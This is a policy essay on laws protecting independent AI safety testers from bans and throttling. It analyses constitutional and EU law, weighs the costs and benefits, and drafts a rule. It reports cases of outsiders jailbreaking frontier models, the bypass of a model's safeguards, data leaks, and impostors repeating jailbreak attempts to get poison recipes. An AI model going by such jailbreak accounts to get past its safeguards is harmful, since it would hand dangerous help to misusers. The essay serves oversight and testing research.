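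Two of Kavanaugh's colleagues replied that the rules covered only companies that promised customers access to the whole internet. A company that openly sold a filtered selection would not have been covered. AI developers openly filter, so they have a good argument from this reply against any law that dictates what their models must answer. The argument is weaker against a law requiring them to provide accounts, because they sell accounts to almost anyone. Kavanaugh now sits on the Supreme Court and joined the majority opinion in *Moody*, so a developer would certainly cite his dissent.

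### Making companies explain themselves

A law might also require a company to tell researchers why it banned them or when it had given them a weaker model. Courts are fairly lenient about rules that make businesses disclose plain facts about what they sell, as long as the burden is reasonable.

Florida and Texas required social media companies to explain each removal. One appeals court thought explaining "millions" of decisions a day was too burdensome, while another thought the companies could expand their existing complaints process. The Supreme Court told both courts to examine the burden more carefully. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, so explaining every ban would be a large task. A duty to explain only the bans of registered researchers would add little work, especially for a company that already handles tens of thousands of appeals.

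Requiring factual notices about throttling is probably constitutional. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the Ninth Circuit let California make companies report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court temporarily blocked a requirement to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risks. By analogy, a state could more easily require Anthropic to disclose that Opus 4.8 wrote an answer, which Anthropic already does, than to estimate how much the switch to that model distorted a study.

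xAI's case against California may clarify this. The law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it while the case continues, finding that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its free-speech claim but not a likelihood, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit had published no decision by November 28, Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

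### Property that is open to the public

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a California rule that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court held that the rule was a taking, however little it cost the farmers, because it gave outsiders a right to enter private land. A developer could argue that a duty to serve gives outsiders a similar right to use its servers.

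The best answer comes from the same decision. The Court distinguished the farms from the PruneYard mall, which welcomed about 25,000 people a day. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, it wrote that rules on how a business "generally open to the public" treats individuals differ from rules that let people into property closed to the public. Claude Fable 5 is open to the public in this sense, but Claude Mythos 5 is not. Marija also doesn't physically enter anything, since she only sends text to a service that exists to receive it.

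If a court found no physical invasion, it would weigh the law's economic impact, its effect on investors' reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action, according to Abbott & Kindermann's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds That Temporary Access to Private Property* (2021). Marija pays the posted price of $420 for her study, so the economic impact on the company is slight. The Constitution also allows takings if the owner gets fair compensation, and the company's own price is good evidence of what is fair. A law requiring free access would be riskier, since a search for rare failures could cost the company far more than a study like hers.

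In May 2026, a company that owns shopping centers asked the Supreme Court to overrule *PruneYard*, arguing that the decision conflicts with a 2018 ruling against making people subsidize other people's speech, according to Inverse Condemnation's *New cert petition time for PruneYard to go* (2026). The Court declined to hear the case on October 5, as the Washington Legal Foundation, which regretted the outcome, reports in *Majestic Realty v. Salazar* (2026). *PruneYard* therefore remains good law, but the Court's refusal to hear the case is not an endorsement of it.

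### Trade secrets

Marija might learn many trade secrets from Anthropic's training data or internal test results, although she learns none by asking a public chatbot about poisons. The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the US government test data on its pesticides, and the government planned to use the data to assess competitors' products and to publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that whether the government had taken Monsanto's depended on the law in force when the company handed over the data.

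| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before late 1972 | Nothing definite | No |
| 1972 to 1978 | To keep marked trade secrets confidential | Yes |
| After 1978 | That the government could use and disclose much of the data | No |

Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks AB 2013 is more vulnerable because it covers models released since 2022, including some that predate the law. A law that opened only the records of future models would therefore be safer. The judge nevertheless found xAI's property claim against AB 2013 unlikely to succeed as presented, because xAI had described its secrets too vaguely. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries under the law.

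Advance warning may not be enough, because Monsanto also got the government registration it needed to sell its pesticides in return for giving up some secrecy. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a similar benefit, and pointed out that raisins are not dangerous pesticides. A frontier model is arguably more like a pesticide than like raisins, but American law doesn't generally require a licence to sell such a model, so the government has less to offer in exchange.

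Secrecy rules are a more reliable solution. If auditors have to keep what they read confidential, as Illinois allows, a trade secret keeps its value. Sokhansanj calls California's permission to redact trade secrets from safety reports a "safety valve" for the same reason. *Cedar Point* also exempts most health and safety inspections, though that helps government inspectors more than independent researchers. Even inspectors generally have to give a business a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker.

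### Overriding the terms of service

OpenAI could object that Marija agreed not to do "unsolicited safety testing". This is probably its weakest objection, because legislatures often override contracts. For example, an employee who agrees to work for less than the minimum wage is still entitled to the minimum wage.

In the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, Congress voided standard contract terms that forbid customers to publish reviews, including a "performance assessment" of a product. Marija's paper would probably count as such an assessment, so the act would protect its publication, but it gives her no right to run the test or keep her account.

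The Constitution bars states, but not Congress, from impairing existing contracts. Courts have long allowed exceptions for laws that serve an important public purpose by reasonable means. A state could avoid most of this problem by applying the law only to terms that users accept after it takes effect. AI companies revise their terms so often that few older contracts would remain after a year or two.

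Some judges also seem skeptical of companies' contract claims against researchers. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* describes the hearing of X's appeal in its case over hate speech research. One judge questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information, though judges' questions only hint at how they will rule.

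### When federal law displaces a state duty

A valid federal law overrides any conflicting state law. A state could stop OpenAI from suing Marija for breach of contract, but it could not cancel OpenAI's federal claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or section 1201.

Developers might invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services when they restrict, in good faith, material they consider objectionable. It also overrides inconsistent state laws, and a federal judge cited it in 2021 when he blocked much of Florida's social media law. Anthropic could argue that it banned Marija to restrict access to poisoning recipes. She could reply that a company that bans a critic for her last paper is not acting in good faith, and that the ban also blocks her harmless questions. The outcome is hard to predict, though Congress could settle the question with a short amendment.

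Congress could instead block state duties altogether, as the pending FRONTIER Act might. A president cannot do this alone. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but it did not repeal any of them.

Under a 2023 Supreme Court decision, California could protect testers who live there, whichever state the developer is in. The Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all the farms were in other states, because the rule applied to sales in California. The state could probably also regulate how companies based in San Francisco treat a customer in Malta, though that would be easier to challenge.

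A federal duty would avoid these conflicts but could expose researchers' access to political pressure. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president can fire the heads of most federal agencies at will. If such an agency decided who counted as a good-faith researcher, a president could pressure it to exclude critics of a friendly company. It would be safer to have courts or state regulators decide.

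### The European version of the argument

EU law also protects the freedom to conduct a business, including the freedom to choose customers, but lawmakers can impose proportionate limits. A limit is proportionate if it helps achieve a legitimate aim, no milder measure would work as well, and the burden is not excessive.

The closest case is *Sky Österreich* (2013). Sky had bought exclusive rights to show Europa League football matches in Austria, and EU law required it to give the public broadcaster ORF access to its signal for short news reports. Sky could charge only the extra cost of providing access, which was zero. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the rule because the public had a strong interest in the news and the clips could last no more than 90 seconds.

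A duty to serve Marija would take less from a developer than this, because she pays the full price, although an AI model, unlike football highlights, could help someone poison a neighbor. OpenAI might say that the EU's code is a milder measure that works just as well. The Commission could answer that the code is voluntary and probably doesn't cover her. Malta probably couldn't impose the duty alone, since the AI Act generally stops member states from adding their own restrictions on AI.

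### Which duties are safest

The table ranks the four possible duties under American law, starting with the one least likely to fail in court.

| Duty | Main objection | What is settled | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not sue researchers | A state cannot cancel federal claims | Legislatures can limit claims under their own laws | Survives, but a state law leaves the federal claims in place |
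| Do not ban or throttle them | Choosing users is expression; Section 230 | Forced access is a speech problem only if it changes the company's own expression | Probably survives if the company can still filter answers for everyone |
| Accept them as customers | It gives outsiders a right to use private property | Businesses open to the public have weaker grounds for excluding people | Probably survives for public models at the posted price, but not for models like Mythos 5 |
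| Open internal systems to them | Trade secrets; forced changes to the model's answers | Trade secrets are property | Survives only in part, mainly for future records that testers must keep secret |

The second and third duties carry similar legal risk. Accepting a new customer demands slightly more of a company than keeping one it has already chosen, but a court that rejected one duty would probably doubt the other too. The fourth is much riskier, so a legislature that wanted all four should write them as separate provisions and state that each stands if a court strikes down another. Otherwise, a ruling against someone else's request for the weights could also end Marija's right to an ordinary account.

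## The argument for prohibiting bans, premise by premise

A legislature confident that its law would survive in court would still have to decide whether to pass it. The argument for forbidding AI companies to ban or throttle good-faith testers has five premises:

1. Independent testers find flaws that developers and their invited evaluators miss.
2. Developers have the power to exclude these testers and a motive to do it.
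3. Developers will not restrain themselves reliably enough without a law.
4. A law can protect testers without sheltering much misuse.
5. The benefits of such a law exceed its costs.

Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only 33% sure of all five.

### Flaws that outsiders found

In 2025 researchers at the security company Radware found a way for attackers to steal private data from Gmail accounts that people had linked to Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool for online research. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that OpenAI told Radware it had fixed the flaw on September 3. Radware saw no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

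In *URGENT* (2026), Adam Uzonyi, who works alone, reported that ChatGPT could leak one user's private data, including health information, to another. He describes a "triage failure" in the handling of his reports. OpenAI's bug bounty program later reopened them, gave the flaw its top priority rating, paid him $2,000 and marked the flaw as fixed. He also writes of "hallucination–breach ambiguity", presumably meaning that a leaked medical record can look the same as one the model made up. A company could therefore easily dismiss a real leak as an invention.

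Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release in June 2026 and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. But Amazon is a business partner that sells access to Claude, so it is not a typical outsider. Anthropic also considered the flaw minor, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

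Companies sometimes know about a flaw before outsiders report it. When researchers disclosed another leak in ChatGPT, OpenAI said it had already identified the underlying problem and deployed a fix (Salmon, 2026, *ChatGPT flaw let hackers steal data via DNS queries*). An outsider's report therefore does not prove that the company had missed the flaw. Uzonyi's case is better evidence of a missed flaw, since a company that already knew about the leak would probably not have needed to reopen his reports.

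A more awkward problem for the premise is that Radware and Uzonyi were doing conventional security research when they found leaks of private data. OpenAI already pays for such research and promises not to sue over it. The proposed law would mainly protect people like Marija, who test whether a model gives dangerous answers.

Outsiders have found plenty of those flaws too. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe research by one of them that tested four frontier models and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of them. A universal jailbreak defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. These jailbreaks combined simple techniques that anyone could look up, so the developers had either missed them or failed to fix them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that also tests models for developers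 by invitation, so the line between insiders and outsiders is less clear than the premise implies.

Outsiders can be useful even if each is much worse at testing than the company's own staff. Suppose a model has 200 flaws, of which the developer finds 160 and invited evaluators find 20 more. If 100 outsiders each have a 1% chance of finding any given one of the remaining 20, and they search independently, together they will find about 13. They will find far fewer if they all try the same tricks from social media. A law that protected only testers with similar training and methods would therefore lose much of the benefit.

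### Whether developers want testers gone

Developers can exclude testers because they control the accounts. Why they would want to is less obvious, since a sensible company would rather learn about a flaw from a safety researcher than from a criminal.

Anthropic's experience in June shows how much an outsider's finding can harm a developer. After the US government learned of Amazon's report, it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1. Anthropic could not easily have banned Amazon, but a company that has lost its best product for almost three weeks over a minor flaw might be more willing to ban an independent researcher.

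Barton-Cooper and Gleave add a legal motive, citing legal scholars' warning that a company's record of a risk could later help someone sue it for negligence. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model would give instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. xAI did not ban him, and its silence could have been a legal strategy or poor handling of email.

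The best evidence against the premise is that several developers pay outsiders to find flaws. The table shows programs described in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence collected up to June 3. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

| Company | What it pays for | Highest reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jailbreaks on harmful biology, and security flaws | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
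| OpenAI | Jailbreaks on biology in GPT-5.5, for two months | $25,000 | Non-disclosure agreement covering everything |
| Google | Security and abuse flaws in its AI products | $20,000 | Researcher chooses when to publish, after giving notice |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws in Meta AI | $30,000 | Researcher gives Meta reasonable time to investigate |
| xAI | Conventional security flaws | $20,000 | Findings stay confidential until xAI closes the report |
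| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | No public program found | – | – |

A company that offers $35,000 for a flaw wants to know about at least some of its flaws. But the two companies that pay for jailbreaks also require the most secrecy. Anthropic's program forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. This suggests that developers want to learn about flaws and to control who else learns about them. Such a company would welcome testers who report privately, but would be more tempted to ban one who publishes.

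There is also some evidence against this. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside assessors may publish their own tests of a released model without the company's approval. The motive is therefore real but mixed, and it probably varies by company.

### Whether public pressure is enough

Most evidence that companies won't restrain themselves concerns promises other than safe harbors. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta 29. The researchers had changed many of the questions and added new companies, which may explain part of the fall. They thought large developers wanted to avoid very low scores but had little incentive to earn high ones.

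The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Pausing is a much bigger sacrifice for a company than tolerating Marija, so a developer could break a pledge to pause and still keep a promise to tolerate her. Still, the pledges to pause were prominent safety commitments, and the companies revised them when they became inconvenient.

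Anthropic's retreat over Fable 5 is the best evidence on the other side. The company apologized within about a day and promised to make its hidden safeguard visible. No regulator could have acted that quickly. The European Commission, for example, needed two years to fine X for obstructing researchers.

The retreat shows that public pressure can work when many people know about a policy and dislike it. Anthropic had disclosed this policy itself, and it annoyed well-known developers and a former White House adviser, among others. A ban on Marija would affect only her, and she would have trouble starting a backlash because hardly anyone has heard of her and the company could truthfully say she had broken its rules.

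An earlier backlash also failed to prevent the secret weakening. Goldman reports that Anthropic faced a wave of complaints in 2026 after quietly changing its programming tool, Claude Code, in ways that developers said made it worse. Those changes may not have been deliberate throttling, but the complaints should have taught the company how much customers dislike finding out later.

Pressure also produces uneven results. After the government's intervention over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a channel for anyone to report hacking-related jailbreaks. It pays nothing but requires no non-disclosure agreement, and researchers may publish after agreeing on timing with Anthropic. Bioweapons-related jailbreaks, which could be more dangerous, still went through the secretive program. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk.

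The third premise is therefore well supported for individual bans, which the public seldom hears about. It is weaker for company-wide policies if companies have to disclose them.

### Impostors

People who want to misuse a model have a reason to call themselves researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons. A law that made it hard to close such people's accounts would be dangerous.

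The law can limit this danger by protecting testers' accounts from suspension while still giving them the same refusals as everyone else. A protected tester could keep asking after the company would have suspended another customer, though, and the extra attempts would help a poisoner whose method of getting past refusals rarely works.

Suppose 100 would-be poisoners use accounts that the filters never flag, and five more register as researchers under false pretenses. They all know a trick that produces a recipe once in 10,000 tries on average. If each of them tries it 10,000 times, each has a 63% chance of getting a recipe. About 63 of the 100 unflagged poisoners succeed, along with about three of the five impostors.

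Registered testers would be looking for the same trick. If their work makes it five percentage points more likely that the company blocks the trick before anyone uses it, the law prevents about as many successes as it allows. If only ten poisoners had escaped the filters instead of 100, the testers would have to raise that chance by about 33 points, which would be hard. The law is therefore most useful where filters already miss many misusers, and least useful where the filters are good and a single success would be a catastrophe. For that reason, it should give no guarantees to people asking about nerve agents.

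This calculation also assumes that the company fixes what testers report. Anthropic did so after Amazon's report, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers dispute how severe a finding is and do not guarantee that they will act on it.

### Copying a model through its outputs

A competitor can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Developers ban accounts for this, and a competitor might claim to be testing safety to avoid a ban.

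Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that the company can often identify accounts used to copy its models only "after substantial distillation has occurred", and that copiers create many fake accounts. Ben Pouladian, a technology investor who quotes him, concludes that rules against copying always take effect late, because the accounts are disposable. If so, copiers would gain little from a law that protects accounts from bans, because someone with thousands of fake accounts could more easily open another than register their name and appeal.

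Safety testing also looks fairly different from copying a model. If the filter blocks 9,000 of Marija's 10,000 questions, a competitor who trained on her results would mostly teach his model to refuse. Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to separate from copying, because a study of how well Claude does AI research would collect the same answers a competitor wants. For those tests, a law could cap the number of answers and let the company suspend anyone who trains a model on them.

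Pouladian owns shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which benefits when more companies build models, so he has an interest in playing down the harm from copying. Whatever his motives, the law should protect a tester's account only while she uses it for testing, and a company that finds good evidence of copying should be free to close the account.

### The cost of reviews and mistakes

Reviewing suspensions could take a lot of staff time if anyone who lost an account could claim protection. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. If the holders of a tenth of those accounts claimed to be researchers and each claim took half an hour to review, the reviews would take 570,000 hours, or about 570 people working full time for six months.

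Suppose instead that only people who had registered beforehand could demand a fast review, and that they brought 2,000 cases every six months. Even if each case took two hours, four people could handle them, and at $100 an hour the reviews would cost $400,000. OpenAI has offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology, and Anthropic has offered $35,000. At those prices, the reviews would pay for themselves if they saved between 12 and 16 such findings. That is quite a lot, though the public may value a fix more than the companies do.

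Ordinary customers can also lose out. The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report flags harmless requests more often when people write and debug code. Everyone also lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks. Both problems came from how the government and Anthropic responded to the finding, but more testing would presumably produce more findings and more chances to overreact.

An agreed scale of severity would help. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure, because several weaker models could do the same thing. The government might have waited in June if it had had such a scale.

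Outside testers can also make mistakes. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, one of its invited cybersecurity testers, misconfigured a test environment and accidentally gave models access to the public internet. Marija only collects text, so she could not easily make the same mistake. A law should set stricter requirements for people who let a model act on computers, including that they isolate their tests.

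One finding can help several companies. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) explains that an attack on one system will often work on others. Filling out forms to report a flaw to a dozen affected organizations could take a day or more, so Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre built a tool that prepares a single report for all of them. In July the tool was still a demonstration and could deliver reports to only a few organizations. If Anthropic banned Marija before she found her flaw, Google and OpenAI might also lose a useful warning.

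The fifth premise is the hardest to establish, because nobody knows how many findings are lost because of bans. But a law limited to registered testers seems to impose so little burden that it would be worthwhile even if it saved only a few findings.

### Downloadable models as a substitute

If flaws carry over from one system to another, perhaps Marija should test a model she can download instead of Claude. No company could ban her, and she would not have to evade anyone's filter.

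After a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, commercial models refused to help the company investigate. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the company's staff instead ran GLM 5.2, an open model, on their own computers to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. This also kept sensitive evidence away from outside companies. Hugging Face recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders have an open model ready.

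That is good advice for someone who needs a tool, but it is less helpful for Marija. She could get ideas from an open model but would still have to try them on Claude, because Anthropic could reasonably ignore a report about somebody else's model.

Still, researchers can do some of their work on downloadable models, which weakens the case for the law a little. The same models also weaken the case against it, because if a poisoner can already get an answer from an open model with no filter, letting him keep an account with Anthropic adds little danger. That reasoning does not apply to abilities that only the best closed models have.

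### Models that customers never see

A duty to customers doesn't cover models that a company keeps internal, which may be the most dangerous. OpenAI said the models behind the Hugging Face break-in included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and that for an internal test it had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports that an investigation dated August 26 identified an internal-only research model as the main cause. Marija could have tested ChatGPT daily without learning about that model.

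The law might even encourage companies to release less, because a developer that has to tolerate testers on a public model could sell it only to chosen partners instead. The effect would probably be small, since a company would lose far more in sales than it could save by avoiding a few thousand testers. But the Fable 5 episode showed that a public finding can take a product off the market, and a company might well consider that risk when deciding who gets its next product.

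Preventing the Hugging Face break-in would have required oversight inside OpenAI, from auditors, embedded evaluators or a regulator. That is a good reason not to treat protecting customers from bans as a complete safety policy. It is a weaker reason to reject such protection, because hundreds of millions of people use the public models, which also have flaws.

### A draft rule

The replies above depend on details, such as who can demand a fast review. A short rule for frontier models on public sale might look like this:

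1. **Who is protected.** Anyone who tests a model to find flaws or dangerous abilities, takes reasonable care not to harm others, and promptly reports serious flaws to the company. For subjects on a published list of dangers, such as poisons, testers must first register their identity and plan with an independent body. The rule guarantees nothing for weapons of mass destruction.
2. **What the company may not do.** It may not refuse, close, limit or slow an account, or give it worse answers, because the person tests models in good faith or publishes the results. It may not suspend a registered tester for setting off filters until she has done so 10,000 times on one version of the model. It may filter her questions as it filters everyone else's.
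3. **Notice.** If the company deliberately weakens an answer or sends a request to a weaker model, it must tell the user with that answer.
4. **Emergencies.** The company may suspend anyone immediately if it has specific evidence of serious danger, copying or fraud.
5. **Reasons.** Within one working day, it must tell a suspended tester which requests caused the suspension and why. It may leave out details that would help an attacker.
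6. **Appeal.** An independent reviewer must decide a registered tester's appeal within five working days. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the account reopens, unless the reviewer has found a continuing danger. Other testers may use the company's own appeals process and the courts.
7. **Remedy.** A registered tester who wins gets her account and any lost credit back, plus $200 for each day of suspension. The company must keep the same version of the model available to her for as many extra days.
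8. **Abuse.** Anyone who lies to obtain protection loses it for three years and may have to pay the company's costs. A company that repeatedly suspends testers without good grounds pays a fine.

The duty to report flaws borrows from laws that Brundage and colleagues use as a model for AI auditing. Under those laws, companies can receive lower penalties if they look for their own violations, disclose them promptly and fix them, except in serious or bad-faith cases. The draft likewise protects testers as long as they behave responsibly.

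Because the payment in clause 7 is fixed, Marija doesn't have to prove what 6,000 missing answers were worth. The company owes it even for an honest mistake, so nobody has to argue about motives. The independent body would keep its list of accounts sealed until the company flagged someone, so the company couldn't easily treat testers better than other users.

The draft's phrase "specific evidence of serious danger" will cause arguments, and a company could call every suspension an emergency. The list of dangerous subjects could also grow until it covered most safety research.

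### One suspension, from flag to outcome

Suppose Marija registers her study of 500 poison questions. Within three days of starting, she has 4,000 answers, and the filter has flagged 3,600 of her requests. The company checks the sealed list, sees that her plan covers poisons, and leaves her account open.

An employee then notices that 60 requests concern pesticides chemically related to nerve agents. He suspends her at 3 p.m. under the emergency clause. This is reasonable, since he cannot tell from the requests whether the plan has changed or someone has stolen her account.

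On Thursday morning the company sends Marija its reasons and identifies the 60 requests. She appeals that afternoon and sends the reviewer her plan. The requests consist of three questions, each of which she asked ten times in English and ten times in Maltese. Two of the questions are in the plan. The third is a variation she added on Tuesday and forgot to register.

The reviewer reads the logs over three working days and rules on Tuesday. Marija gets her account back, but she must delete the 20 answers to the unregistered question and not ask it again. The company pays her $1,200 for six days and keeps the model version available for six extra days. She finishes the following Monday with 9,980 answers.

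She finds that the chatbot gives a usable recipe 4% of the time in Maltese and 0.1% in English. She tells the company, which retrains its filter. She then publishes the rates without the recipes.

If the reviewer had found 300 unregistered questions about hiding a poisoning from the police, the suspension would have stood, and the reviewer could have withdrawn Marija's protection. Under the present rules, Marija would have had to fill in a form and wait whether or not she had asked such questions.

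### Two narrower rules

A legislature could keep only the third and fifth clauses, so that companies had to disclose throttling and explain bans but could otherwise treat testers as they liked. Or it could keep the whole procedure but offer it only to researchers with approved credentials.

| Situation | Draft rule | Disclosure only | Vetted researchers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company secretly weakens some answers | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden only for vetted researchers |
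| It suspends Marija on the third day | Decision within five working days of her appeal | She learns why | Same as the draft rule, if she qualifies |
| It bans a hobbyist for publishing a test of bias | Forbidden, but his remedies are slow | He learns why | Allowed |
| Someone finds a leak by accident | Protected if he reports it | He learns why if the company bans him | Probably unprotected |
| Impostors keep their accounts | A few | None because of the rule | Very few |
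| Cost of reviews | Moderate | Very low | Low |

Disclosure is the easiest of the three to defend. It would have prevented the secret weakening of Fable 5, and it gives no new protection to people who misuse models. Fable 5's filters interrupted Pouladian while he was writing an introduction to biotechnology, and he wants companies to publish their filters' thresholds and how often the filters block ordinary work. Publishing exact thresholds could help people evade the filters, but publishing error rates would be fairly safe and would help customers compare them.

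His own case also shows the limits of disclosure. He complained, but he finished his work and kept paying for Claude. Customers who find a filter merely annoying will not put much pressure on a company, and they have even less reason to leave because it banned a stranger. Disclosure would tell Marija why she lost her account, but she would still be missing the other 6,000 answers.

Protecting only vetted researchers would solve her problem, since a university toxicologist would probably qualify, and it would keep out most impostors. But the vetters may favor people they already know. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that organizations without a relationship with an AI company often cannot get full access to its models. She also notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, which leaves fewer independent people with the usual credentials.

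Uzonyi would be a difficult case for a vetting committee. He had no institution behind him, and he called his finding a "non-malicious discovery", which suggests that he may not have set out to test anything. If he found it by accident, he could not have registered in advance. The draft rule protects such a person on most subjects as long as he reports what he found, and requires vetting only on the subjects where an impostor could do the most damage.
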